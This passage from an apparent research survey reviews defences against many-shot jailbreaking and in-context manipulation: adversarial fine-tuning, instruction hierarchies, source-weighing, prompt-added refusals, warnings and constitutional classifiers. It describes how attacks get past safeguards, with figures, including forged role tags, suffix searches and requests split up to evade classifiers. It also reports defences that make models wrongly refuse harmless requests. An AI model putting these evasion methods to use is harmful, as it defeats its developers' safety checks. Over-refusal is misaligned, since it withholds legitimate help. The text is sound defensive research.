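Reading the whole set would help less with the farming examples, because they are appropriate together as well as separately. The harm appears only when someone later asks about people, so to anticipate it a reviewer would have to guess where the model might misapply the lesson. Choosing a remedy also depends on knowing where this happens. In the privacy experiment, adding 50 good examples from the affected area brought misalignment down to its original level, whereas up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce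 it.

Filters for prompts face a similar problem, because the effect of a text depends on its presentation. A filter that checked only the eight financial answers would have to treat them the same whether they appeared as demonstrations or as documents, although Gemini gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time with demonstrations and 0.6% with documents. A filter for harmful content might also miss demonstrations of false but harmless beliefs, which a fact-checker could have caught. When Liu and colleagues used such demonstrations, Gemini still gave misaligned answers about 16% of the time.

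Developers can test the finished model instead of judging its training examples, but the tests need to include cues that could trigger bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined models after common remedies for emergent misalignment, such as mixing in harmless training data, had been applied. The models behaved well on ordinary test questions but misbehaved when the questions contained cues from the original training context.

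## Training a model to resist bad examples and to weigh their source

Besides filtering examples, a developer can train a model on prompts full of harmful demonstrations and reward replies that don't follow them. Anil and colleagues tried this and judged the results by the intercept (how unlikely the behaviour is at the start) and the exponent (how fast added demonstrations make it more likely). At an exponent of zero, adding demonstrations would not make the behaviour more likely.

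### Training that only raised the intercept

Anil and colleagues first measured the power law at several points during ordinary training, covering both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, and reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model gave fewer harmful answers when shown no demonstrations, which raised the intercept, but the exponent did not fall. They warn that combining the demonstrations with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again.

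They then trained the model against the attack itself. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote harmless replies to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested the model on prompts with up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they took a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and replaced the usual safety prompts with attacks of up to ten demonstrations, so that harmful replies earned a low score. Both methods raised the intercept and left the exponent largely unchanged. The results were qualitatively the same even when attacks made up half of the training prompts, and the floor $K$ barely changed.

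The training also changed how the model responded to good examples. Before it, demonstrations of harmless answers made further harmless answers more likely. Afterwards, they had no such effect. Anil and colleagues attribute this to the model having already learned to give such answers. Because the harmless test answers resembled the training data, the result is weak evidence about whether the model could still learn something else from its prompt, such as a new translation task.

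### Training that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery got a more encouraging result. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. In the attack examples, an assistant answered between 8 and 49 harmful questions or insulted the user between 8 and 65 times, then replied properly to the last message. The training rewarded only that last reply. The rest of the data consisted of ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles that a model can solve only by learning from examples.

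They combined this with a second defence. A company that hosts a model can delete role tags, the markers that separate user and assistant messages, from whatever a user types. The user then cannot pass off invented replies as the assistant's own. An attacker may make up other labels instead, so the researchers used made-up labels in half of the training attacks and in their tests of tag removal.

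Two language models judged whether the replies given after 48 demonstrations (28 for the third set) were appropriate. Each cell in the table averages their verdicts on 100 prompts.

| Demonstrations | No defence | Tags removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, same source as the training data | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful answers, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
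| Harmful answers, third source | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Removing the tags stopped harmful answers but not insults. The researchers suspect that this small model failed to make sense of the made-up labels, in which case a larger model would benefit less. The earlier experiments on Claude 2.0 support this. Unfamiliar labels changed the intercept there but hardly changed the exponent, and if anything the attack worked better. As the number of demonstrations grew, the model's internal representations of the unfamiliar labels became more like those of the real tags.

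Ackerman and Panickssery plotted the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers on logarithmic axes and found that fine-tuning had removed the downward slope for three of the four sets. Demonstrations still had some effect on the fourth, which shared a source with the training data. Its slope was −0.022 with tag removal alone and −0.011 after fine-tuning. Extrapolating from this, they expect the fine-tuned model to start producing harmful answers at around 256 demonstrations, which would need a context window about four times as long as the one they used.

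The fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless examples, at least on the one task tested. It had to infer from up to 64 examples that it should turn strings of ones and zeros into the words "odds" and "evens", and it did this as well as before fine-tuning. However, the task was artificial, and the training data had included similar puzzles. Wrongful refusals became rarer, and scores on a general conversation test did not change significantly. In long harmless conversations, though, the judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the fine-tuned model's.

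### Why the two results differ

Ackerman and Panickssery write that their fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set unless the training data included made-up labels. Varying the labels may force a model to recognise the pattern itself instead of the markers around it.

The studies also covered different numbers of demonstrations. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten and tested on up to three times as many, while Ackerman and Panickssery never tested a prompt with more demonstrations than their longest training prompt. A model might learn to resist attacks of a familiar length and still fail to resist longer ones. This probably doesn't fully explain the different results, since Anil and colleagues also tested short prompts, but nobody has shown a flat slope far beyond the training range. The models differed as well. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned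 faster from demonstrations, and Meta had already given Llama 3.1 some training against many-shot attacks.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams fitted their curves. A straight line on logarithmic axes assumes that the floor $K$ is zero. If it is not, the slope after $n$ demonstrations is

$$\frac{d \log \text{NLL}}{d \log n} = -\alpha\,\frac{C n^{-\alpha}}{C n^{-\alpha} + K}$$

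If training raises the floor $K$ until it equals $C n^{-\alpha}$ but leaves the exponent $\alpha$ unchanged, the slope becomes half as steep. The flatter lines for Llama could therefore reflect a higher floor, a lower exponent or both. Each of these is worse for an attacker, and Anil and colleagues name a higher floor as an acceptable solution.

No later study appears to have repeated either experiment on a larger model. Chen and colleagues returned to many-shot attacks in 2026 but intervened while the model was running instead of retraining it. Training the same model with each recipe and testing both versions on prompts several times longer than any in training could settle the question.

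### Ranking text by where it comes from

Both experiments taught a model which behaviour to refuse, but developers can also teach it whose text to follow. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that models were vulnerable because they gave strangers' text the same priority as the developer's instructions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to put system messages first, user messages second and the output of tools such as web search last.

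A model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a user asks for answers in Spanish, the chatbot should comply. If the user tells the chatbot that it is now a gardening assistant, it should ignore the instruction or refuse. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

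Resistance improved by up to 63% on the kinds of attack used in training and by up to 34% on kinds left out. Training worked much better than explaining the ranking in a system message. But in two tests made of harmless requests that resemble attacks, the trained model ignored or refused more of them.

Jailbreaks were among the kinds of attack left out of training, yet resistance to them rose by more than 30%. Ranking system text above user text cannot explain that gain, because the researchers put the jailbreak in the system message in these tests. The model may instead have become less likely to follow text that looks like an attack.

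Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as an explicit rule, with a developer rank between system and user. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $C_i$ the set that satisfies the instructions at rank $i$. Starting from the top,

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

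Researchers trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning while a second model continually generated instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against human testers who adapted their attacks. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a safety policy. However, the model won 66% of chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71%, and scored somewhat lower on a measure of the style users prefer.

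Under this rule, demonstrations without any instruction add no $C_i$, so they don't change the set of permitted responses. A model that obeys the rule will refuse a behaviour the system message bans, however many demonstrations of it follow. But if no instruction bans the behaviour, ranking doesn't stop the demonstrations from influencing which of the permitted responses the model gives.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines an instruction more broadly, as any expectation about behaviour that a message conveys in its context, and this could cover demonstrations. An email, for example, can be plain data in one conversation and an implied order to share project details in another. On this definition, a long run of harmful exchanges amounts to an instruction to continue. The paper ranks earlier conversation below the user's messages and above tool output, so any higher-ranked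 rule would override that instruction, but the model would still have to recognise it.

Other work adds more levels to the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, which give ten pairs that can conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) allows any number of ranks, even within one message, and found that changing the numbers used to label them affected models' behavior even when the order stayed the same. Models trained on a ranking do not always follow it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can give a user's unsafe request more internal weight than the system message that forbids it.

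### Can models discount a source with a motive?

Rank depends on the channel through which text arrives. An honest user and a swindler who both type into the same box get the same rank, so telling them apart requires some judgement about motives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested this with a model of advice from psychology. It assumes that a speaker tries to steer the listener towards actions $a$ with a high joint reward:

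$$R(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

Here $R_L$ is the listener's gain, $R_S$ is the speaker's, and $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 to 1. A rational listener considers why the speaker gave the advice and discounts it when the speaker had something to gain. The speaker is at worst selfish, at $\lambda = 0$, so the model does not include an adversary who wants the listener to be wrong.

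In one experiment, language models judged recommendations about finance, property and medicine from 16 speakers, who ranged from strangers to lovers and earned between nothing and $1,000 for recommending the product. The researchers also asked each model how trustworthy the speakers were and how strong their incentives were, then calculated what a rational listener with those views would conclude. GPT-4o's judgements correlated with that calculation at 0.91, and those of three other large models at 0.79 to 0.88. The correlations for three reasoning models were lower, at 0.33 to 0.72.

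The consistency nearly vanished with real advertising. The researchers took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and asked three of the large models about the products. Correlations were between −0.01 and 0.19. Asking the model in one sentence to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31, and shorter transcripts gave better results than long ones. A low correlation here means that the model's opinion of the channel had little bearing on its opinion of the product, not that the model believed the advert.

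Those models date from early 2025 or before. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, as agents that had to find a safe download, pick the best offer among online listings or choose a secure code change. Another model, GPT-5, advised them and was secretly either helpful or malicious. The agents solved about 71% of the tasks without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with malicious advice.

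The agents could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the helpful advisor's proposed actions at 0.54 on average and the malicious advisor's at −0.47. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents trusted the advisor too readily, even though they could judge the advice.

### Is a suspicious model worth having?

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative. The second, a "vigilance harness", asks the model in separate contexts what the advice recommends, how valuable that action is and what the model would do without advice. It then updates an estimate $\lambda$ of the advisor's usefulness and follows the advice only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\tau$, the model's own success rate on such tasks. (If the advice matches the model's own choice, there is nothing to decide.)

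The table combines the average changes they report with the average results above.

| Defence | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

An agent without any advisor solves 71%, so the harness protects it mainly by making it ignore the advice. The arithmetic shows why. $\lambda$ starts at one half, and with the settings in the paper, a first piece of advice with estimated value $v$ moves it to

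$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{v\,|v|}{4}$$

A model with a success rate of 0.71 would need $v$ above 0.92 to prefer the advice to its own choice. Advice of the average helpful value, 0.54, brings $\lambda$ only to 0.57. Two of the three environments involved a single decision, so the advisor could not earn more trust in those two.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common malicious advice is. On these averages, the harness is worth using if more than about 32% of advisors are malicious, and the warning if more than about 46% are. These thresholds are rough because the experiment had only 24 tasks. They also weight all failures equally, although one wiped computer could easily be worse than several missed bargains.

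Similar drawbacks appear outside advice-taking. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models changed an answer because a user disagreed with how often they changed it because a credible source disagreed. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted the credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct and would have fixed a mistake. System prompts meant to reduce deference to the user also reduced the use of credible sources. In open models, removing the few weights that most supported deference had the same side effect.

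The best argument for vigilance is that it could handle examples no filter would catch, such as 2, 2, 2. The ratings agents gave to malicious advice also suggest that models already have an ability developers could build on.

However, people often use examples because they can't easily describe a task. A user may want an odd format, or labels that contradict normal usage, and the model has little evidence of that user's honesty beyond a handful of strange demonstrations, which would look much the same coming from an attacker. A model that learned from examples only when given good reasons would be safer but considerably less useful.

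Vigilance also needs reliable information about the source. An attacker who writes the prompt can also write the description of who chose the examples. Repetition can overcome a preference for credible sources, too. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of contradictory facts about invented people and places. Most of the models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. This could weaken source-weighing as a defence against attacks that consist of hundreds of similar examples. Training may help, since fine-tuning cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

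Under a more modest policy, a model would learn a format or a task from any user's demonstrations, but no demonstration could override its safety training. The fine-tuned Llama came close to this, since it resisted harmful demonstrations and still learned the puzzle with ones and zeros. Such a model distinguishes examples by what they demonstrate, so it doesn't have to infer anyone's motives. The policy doesn't protect against slanted examples of a harmless task, and the developer has to know in advance which behaviours to forbid.

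### Keeping the demonstrations fixed

A model that refuses to continue a harmful pattern may have weighed the source of the examples, or it may just have learned to recognise that kind of pattern. To tell which, researchers could keep the examples, their order and the final question the same and change only a statement about who chose the examples.

The number example from the start suits this test because Bayes' rule gives the right answers and the prompt contains nothing harmful. The prompt would include the three possible concepts ("only the number 2", "even numbers up to 202" and "whole numbers up to 202"), a statement that they are equally likely, and the examples 2, 2, 2.

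| Statement about the examples | Correct belief in "only the number 2" |
|---|---|
| A computer picked numbers blindly from 1 to 202 and then checked that they fit | 33% |
| A computer drew them at random from the concept | Over 99.999% |
| A helpful teacher chose them | Over 99.999% |
| Someone chose the true examples most likely to mislead a learner who expects random draws | 33% |

A model that only copies patterns would give the same answer in every row. A model that reacts to the mere mention of a hostile person would change its answer in the last row but might miss the difference between the first two, where nobody has a motive.

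For behaviours without a known right answer, the statement itself could distort the result, because a warning can make a model more cautious whatever examples follow. The researchers would therefore compare the demonstrations $D$ with neutral ones $D_0$ of the same length under each statement $s$:

$$E_s = \log P(a \mid s, D, q) - \log P(a \mid s, D_0, q)$$

Here $a$ is the demonstrated kind of answer to the question $q$. If the model only copies, $E_s$ should be the same for every statement. Repeating the measurement with increasing numbers of demonstrations would show whether the statement changes the exponent or only the intercept, and so whether a long enough prompt could outweigh the statement. A sensible control is to vary an irrelevant fact, such as the chooser's name.

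Shapira and colleagues come closest to this design. They gave models multiple-choice questions with an added claim supporting a wrong answer, and changed only the claim's stated source. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, and more often as the source's stated record of correct answers improved. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which suggests that it was not just trying to please the user. But the study used claims rather than sets of demonstrations, and it described how accurate the source was, not how it chose examples. Liu and colleagues did use demonstrations when they compared Grok 4.1's own replies with tool output, but they changed where the text appeared in the conversation and did not specify who had chosen it.

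People have already taken a version of the test in Alister and colleagues' rectangle game, which varied what players were told about who provided the clues but kept the clues the same. Running the same game on language models would allow a direct comparison with people.

Researchers should also vary the position of the statement about the examples' source, placing it in the system message in some trials and beside the demonstrations, where an attacker could have written it, in others. If a model believes an attacker's note saying that a trusted expert chose the examples, its sensitivity to sources makes it easier to mislead.

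## Adding to, cleaning or screening the prompt

Many companies build on a model they cannot retrain, because they can use it only through its developer's API. They can still defend it by changing the text it receives and checking the text it produces. Several of these defences add words to a prompt that the attacker is also writing, so they work only if the defender's words influence the model more than the attacker's do.

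### Refusals before the user's text

Wei and colleagues also adapted their attack into an in-context defence, which places one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's prompt. They tested it with requests from AdvBench. The table gives the success rates on Llama 2.

| Attack | No defence | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix transferred from other models | 21% | 0% | 0% |
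| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 26% | 16% | 2% |
| Suffix search on Llama 2 itself (GCG) | 38% | 26% | 20% |
| Prefix search on Llama 2 itself (AutoDAN) | 54% | 36% | 27% |

A suffix here is a string of characters that an automated search produces and the attacker adds to the request. The transferred suffix came from a search on other models, so it was not adapted to Llama 2 or to the refusals. The searches on Llama 2 itself ran with the refusals in the prompt, which simulates an attacker who knows of the defence. The refusals still helped, but at least a fifth of the attacks succeeded.

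Refusals were less effective against long runs of harmful demonstrations. On Vicuna, two refusals cut the success rate from 8% to 1% with one harmful demonstration, from 45% to 36% with five, and from 87% to 56% with ten. Anil and colleagues put 20 refusals by Claude 2.0 before 205 harmful demonstrations, and the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. On Llama 3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues put ten refusals before 32 harmful demonstrations, and the rate fell from 63.5% to 55.0%.

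A suffix contains no examples of harmful behaviour for the refusals to outweigh, but a prompt with 205 harmful demonstrations does. If every example is equally strong, as in the simplest case of the mixture theorem, 20 refusals cancel 20 harmful demonstrations and leave 185. The defender could add more refusals, but the attacker could also add more demonstrations, and the defender has to include the refusals in every honest user's prompt too. Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack.

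One or two example refusals in the prompt have little effect on a model's speed or its performance on language tasks. On Vicuna, two of them increased the running time by 2% and lowered the average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 70.3 to 69.8. GLUE does not test whether the model began to refuse harmless requests that merely look dangerous.

Ordinary helpful exchanges may also weaken an attack. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, put $N_b$ harmless exchanges before $N_h$ harmful ones and fitted the probability $p$ that a model complies with a new harmful request:

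$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ was −0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.20 for Gemma 4 31B. If the logarithms are natural, 31 harmless exchanges would cut the odds of compliance roughly in half. The harmless exchanges had no significant effect on OLMo 3.1 32B and made GPT-OSS-20B slightly more likely to give harmful answers. An earlier version of OLMo, trained only by imitation, also became more compliant after harmless exchanges. Further training on preferences removed that effect.

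The mixture of two behaviours does not predict any of these changes. A model should answer a harmless question the same way under the harmful behaviour as under the safe one, so the exchange gives no evidence about which behaviour it is following. Dai and Patel suggest that Llama and Gemma infer a "helpful and harmless" assistant from the ordinary exchanges. They were studying how models learn from mixed examples and did not test the idea as a defence, either with or without an attacker who knew about it.

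### Written warnings

Anil and colleagues had much more success with written instructions. Before the prompt, they added a paragraph telling Claude 2.0 that the question might be meant to trick it but might also be harmless, and that it was free to refuse. After the prompt, they added a one-sentence reminder to reply only if doing so did not conflict with its principles. The success rate of attacks with 205 harmful demonstrations fell from 61% to 2%, and shorter attacks also had low success rates.

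The refusals were examples placed only at the start of the prompt, while the warnings were instructions placed at both ends. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from using instructions instead of examples and how much from placing a warning at the end.

Some evidence suggests that safety instructions work less well when they are far from the attack. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested written safety instructions in the system message as a baseline for a method that changes a model's weights or activations. On Qwen3.5-4B, the instructions worked about as well as that method against short attacks. When the researchers inserted text from old books between the instructions and the attack, protection shrank as the text grew, until the model did worse with the instructions than without them. They suggest that the model attends less to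 distant instructions. If so, the reminder at the end may have provided much of the protection on Claude 2.0, though the two experiments used very different models and attacks.

The instructions also gave Qwen little protection against multi-turn attacks. In these attacks, the attacker responds to the model's replies, and so can adapt to a defence without knowing what it is.

Anil and colleagues did not test their warnings against an attacker who had read them, and they left measuring any loss of usefulness to later work. That loss could be considerable. In the advice experiments by Robinson and colleagues, a warning helped agents resist malicious advice but also made them less successful when the advice was good.

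### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues moved the refusal to the end. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange after the user's request, consisting of a question about getting round security checks and a short refusal. The exchange is the same for every user and every model. They also tried it in other positions on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Position of the refusal | 32 demonstrations, HarmBench | 32 demonstrations, AdvBench | Gradual escalation, HarmBench |
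|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

In gradual escalation, the attacker approaches a forbidden subject over several turns. Ten refusals placed before the demonstrations reduced attack success on HarmBench to 55.0%, only three points below the rate with a single refusal at the start. The position of the refusals affected success far more than their number.

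The defence also worked on other models. Attack success with 32 demonstrations on HarmBench fell from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In tests with up to 256 demonstrations on four models, attack success under the defence never rose much above 4%.

The measured side effects were small. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 78.1 to 77.8, and its score on a test of long documents fell from 27.0 to 26.8. Chen and colleagues measured unnecessary refusals with XSTest, whose safe questions resemble dangerous ones, and OKTest, which uses everyday questions.

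| Defence | Llama, XSTest | Llama, OKTest | Qwen, XSTest | Qwen, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 8.0% | 19.3% | 1.6% |
| SafeEnd | 9.2% | 8.4% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| MUSE (retrains the model) | 28.0% | 17.0% | 25.6% | 11.6% |

SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 demonstrations. On these figures it is the best of the defences that add little computing time, but Chen and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew the added exchange, and they list more adaptive adversaries as future work. Such a test matters more than usual because the added text never changes, so an attacker who learned it could prepare for it wherever SafeEnd is used.

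### Which request is the model answering?

With SafeEnd, the model reads the harmful demonstrations, the user's request, and then an unrelated request followed by a refusal. The user's request is still unanswered, so the model could return to it, or it could take the refusal as final and refuse again. Chen and colleagues do not specify which role markers surround the added exchange, and these could affect the outcome.

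When the user's question is harmless, the model evidently returns to it, because otherwise its mathematics score would have collapsed. It also handles conversations, since Llama's score on MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, fell only from 7.1 to 7.0. When the question is harmful, a low attack success rate shows that the model gave no harmful answer, but not why. The model may have recognised the request as harmful or lost track of it.

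The results for attacks over several turns make the second possibility worth checking. SafeEnd cut the success rate of two such attacks to 0.0% on all four models in the main comparison and on both sets of requests. One of these attacks had succeeded every time against GPT-4o on AdvBench. Both depend on the continuity of a conversation, which an unrelated exchange could disrupt whatever it contains. A control could put a harmless question and answer in the same place. If the success rate fell nearly as far, the interruption would explain most of the effect. Either mechanism might be good enough for a company that only wants to block harmful answers, but the two could fail in different circumstances.

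Based on the drift they observed in the request's activations, Chen and colleagues propose a third explanation: the refusal acts like a corrective training step and pulls the request's representation back to the region that triggers refusals. This cannot be right as it stands, because models such as Llama process text from left to right, so the activations at the user's request depend only on the request and the text before it. An exchange that comes after the request can change only later activations.

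They also argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful demonstrations because it produces an unusually strong update. This explanation seems incomplete, because a refusal at the start should then work well too, but it lowered success by only 5.5 points.

### What position means for the Bayesian account

The effect of position is also a problem for the simple mixture of safe and harmful behaviour. Suppose a prompt contains $h$ harmful demonstrations and $s$ refusals, all equally strong. The harmful share after the model reads them, $\lambda'$, follows from

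$$\frac{\lambda'}{1-\lambda'} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,e^{\Delta(h-s)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share at the start and $\Delta$ is the strength of one example. With 32 harmful demonstrations and one refusal, the exponent is $31\Delta$ wherever the refusal stands. The account therefore predicts the same success rate in all three positions. Allowing some examples to be stronger than others does not help, because the refusal was the same each time. Nor does it help that a success rate is not the same thing as a harmful share, since equal shares should still produce equal rates.

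In the experiment, the refusal divided the attacker's odds of success by about 1.3 at the start, 2.4 in the middle and 40 at the end.

One way to repair the mixture account is to give later examples more weight. Dai and Patel's finding of a strong recency bias supports this, and the difference between the start and the middle is consistent with it. But the last position is also the only one after the request. A trial with the refusal between the last harmful demonstration and the request would separate the effect of recency from the effect of coming after the request, but Chen and colleagues did not report one. If success in that trial were close to 4%, recency would explain the result. If it were close to 40%, the mixture account would need more than new weights.

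### Cleaning the prompt and limiting its length

A company can also remove or block suspicious text. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, deleting role tags worked well against harmful demonstrations but less well against insults. A perplexity filter, which screens for text that a language model predicts poorly, did little in Chen and colleagues' tests. It lowered the success rate of attacks with 32 demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 56.5%, and took about 0.9 seconds for a prompt with 64 demonstrations. Such filters can catch the odd strings used in suffix attacks, but harmful demonstrations are fluent prose, as Wei and colleagues had pointed out.

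Limiting the length of prompts doesn't require judging their content. In a statement published with their paper, Anil and colleagues call a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely. They prefer other solutions because users would lose the benefits of long inputs.

The limit might have to be very low. The 15 harmful demonstrations that overcame Vicuna's refusals fitted into about 4,000 tokens, so a limit that excluded them would also exclude a long essay. Stronger models may withstand more demonstrations, but an attacker who knows the limit can combine demonstrations with other methods. When Anil and colleagues did this in HarmBench tests of Claude 2.0, the success rate of 128-demonstration attacks rose from 31% to about 40%.

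A looser limit could still prevent some failures, including those that Kim and colleagues produced with long stretches of meaningless filler. A filter for harmful content would let such filler through. In their test with long demonstrations, half the window would have been a sensible limit for Llama-3.1-70B. But short demonstrations often succeeded even at that length, so a company would need to test its own model before choosing a limit.

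### Classifiers that check prompts and answers

Another approach leaves the prompt unchanged and uses a second model to screen the conversation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system that Anthropic built to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They then added paraphrases, translations and simulated attacks, including long ones.

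The system uses an input classifier to check the prompt and an output classifier to check the answer as the model writes it. The output classifier updates its estimate of harm after every token, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Because the output classifier reads only the answer, harmful demonstrations in the prompt cannot influence it directly, even if they have steered the model.

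Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and described its architecture to them. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Participants could resubmit after learning which answers had counted as successes. They spent more than 3,000 hours by the researchers' estimate and sent in 113 reports, but no reported method drew answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. None of the partly successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. The most successful methods reworded questions to sound harmless or produced very long answers that scored well with the automatic grader.

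The prototype was unusable because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, trained with more examples of permitted content and aimed at chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of a large set of automated attacks, including some designed to get past classifiers, from 86% to below 5%. However, Sharma and colleagues did not repeat the human contest on this version.

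Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in terms that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. Each part could pass inspection separately, much as training examples can pass an item-by-item filter. The new system therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

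Reading every exchange with a larger classifier took 50% more compute than the older design. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from activations the guarded model has already computed. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the larger classifier.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found by testers | Attempts |
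|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Probe followed by exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

A serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those were presumably real attacks, so the rate of false refusals would be lower.

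The savings are clear, but the gain in security is less certain. At the older design's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours, but experts outside the contest found some for an intermediate version without the probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

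Long runs of demonstrations could cause two problems for the new design. Unlike the older output classifier, the exchange classifier reads the attacker's examples along with the answer. The probe depends on the guarded model's activations, and Chen and colleagues showed that harmful demonstrations can shift those towards the harmless side. Neither problem has appeared in the published tests. The probe uses every layer of a much larger model and tends to make different mistakes from the text classifier, so the two together did better than either alone. But when comparing probes with classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues cut the recorded attacks off at 20,000 tokens, while the longest prompts in the original many-shot study were close to 70,000.

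These classifiers also cover only the subjects in their constitution. The final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model most vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking in the November 2026 comparison. The two results are compatible because the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench mostly concern other subjects, such as fraud, harassment and hacking. Anthropic could extend the constitution to those subjects, but this might cause more false refusals. Insults and reckless advice are harder to define by subject, and a set of true but slanted examples may lead to a wrong answer that contains nothing forbidden.
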